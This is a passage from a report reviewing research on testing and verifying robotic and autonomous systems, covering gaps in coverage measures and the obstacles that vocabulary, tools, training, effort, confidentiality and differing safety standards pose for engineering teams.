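Two large reviews cover published research, which may differ from what companies do. For the first, *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz searched for papers published up to 2019 and selected 195 studies from more than 10,000 results.

The studies introduced 37 new tools, 30 of which were available to the public. Researchers had evaluated only about one method in ten in an industrial setting. The review gives the number as 20, but it lists one study twice. Only about a third of the studies measured how efficient or effective their method was, or how much of the system's behaviour the tests covered. Most of these measures appeared in only one study each, so an engineer choosing between two methods would rarely find them assessed by the same measure.

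Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, compared 247 papers on robot testing with general standards for software testing. They counted 47 papers on tests based on a robot's specified behaviour and only two on tests based on its code. They found none on statement testing, which checks whether tests have run every line of a program, or on branch testing, which checks whether they have followed every path out of each decision.

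They also found no papers on boundary value analysis, in which testers try values at the edges of each permitted range. This simple technique could have exposed the boundary faults in RoboStar's pod and the air-taxi copilot.

These zeros don't prove that robot engineers never use such techniques, since they may consider them too routine to write about. The counts also depend on how reviewers sort papers. Araujo and colleagues list eight studies that measured coverage of a program's or model's structure, including two that used BERT 2. But both reviews, like Sifakis and Harel, identify the lack of agreed coverage measures as a problem.

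### Which obstacles are well documented?

The strongest evidence is for differences in vocabulary. It includes JPL's 511 fields and Nolte and Maurer's comparison of two car-safety standards with a general systems engineering standard. ISO 26262 starts from an "item definition" and ISO 21448 from a "specification and design", two documents that contain much of the same information. Even "scenario" means different things to driving specialists and systems engineers. Chur and colleagues also had trouble with boundaries of this kind. When two of them independently read each of 160 abstracts, they agreed on whether to include the paper only 71% of the time, although vague abstracts may be part of the reason.

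There is also good evidence of incompatible tools, mostly from individual projects. Jama can't derive several record types from a common one, so JPL has to copy the shared fields into each type and keep them consistent. It also can't notify other programs when something changes, so JPL's software has to check for changes at intervals. The team behind NASA's inspection rover compared some of its models by eye. Araujo and colleagues list nearly 60 existing tools that researchers used. The most common, the Gazebo simulator and the robot software platform ROS, appear in only 13 studies each. Some of this variety is useful, because a simulator can't replace a proof assistant. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors or hours of work the incompatibilities cause.

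The evidence on training is weaker. JPL's practices diverged after its training fell out of date, but the new database arrived at the same time, so it is hard to know which mattered more. Nolte and Maurer mention that system modelling is hard to learn and that few people understand both modelling and the system being modelled, but they rely on earlier work and did no survey of their own. OMG (2026) launched a certification programme for SysML version 2 in June, which should make qualified people easier to identify, but it is too early to know whether certification improves their work.

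Nearly everyone mentions the effort involved, but few measure it. JPL's workshops took at most 348 hours of participants' time, which is very little for an organisation that builds spacecraft. Converting old records could take far more time, but the paper gives no figure for that. The RoboStar team provides one of the few available estimates, but it covers only the time needed to fill in a template, not to learn the method or build the model.

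Confidentiality is a plausible reason that engineering teams stay apart, but it is poorly documented. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues suggest that trade secrets explain why only 9% of their respondents came from the car industry, compared with 33% in an earlier survey. But the earlier survey was about software modelling in general, so it may have reached different people. The carmakers' objection to outside reviewers of safety cases is some evidence that trade secrets matter to them.

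Regulations clearly differ. ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace safety requirements to the hardware and software design, ISO 21448 only calls traceability "desirable", and the general engineering standard requires a record of it for every process. A company that makes both cars and drones must also satisfy different authorities. It is less clear how much these differences keep engineers apart. JPL's projects shared an employer, a verification plan and a database, but they still developed hundreds of different fields. Common regulations and fewer trade secrets might help companies work together, but JPL's experience suggests that their teams would still develop different ways of working unless someone maintained a common one.
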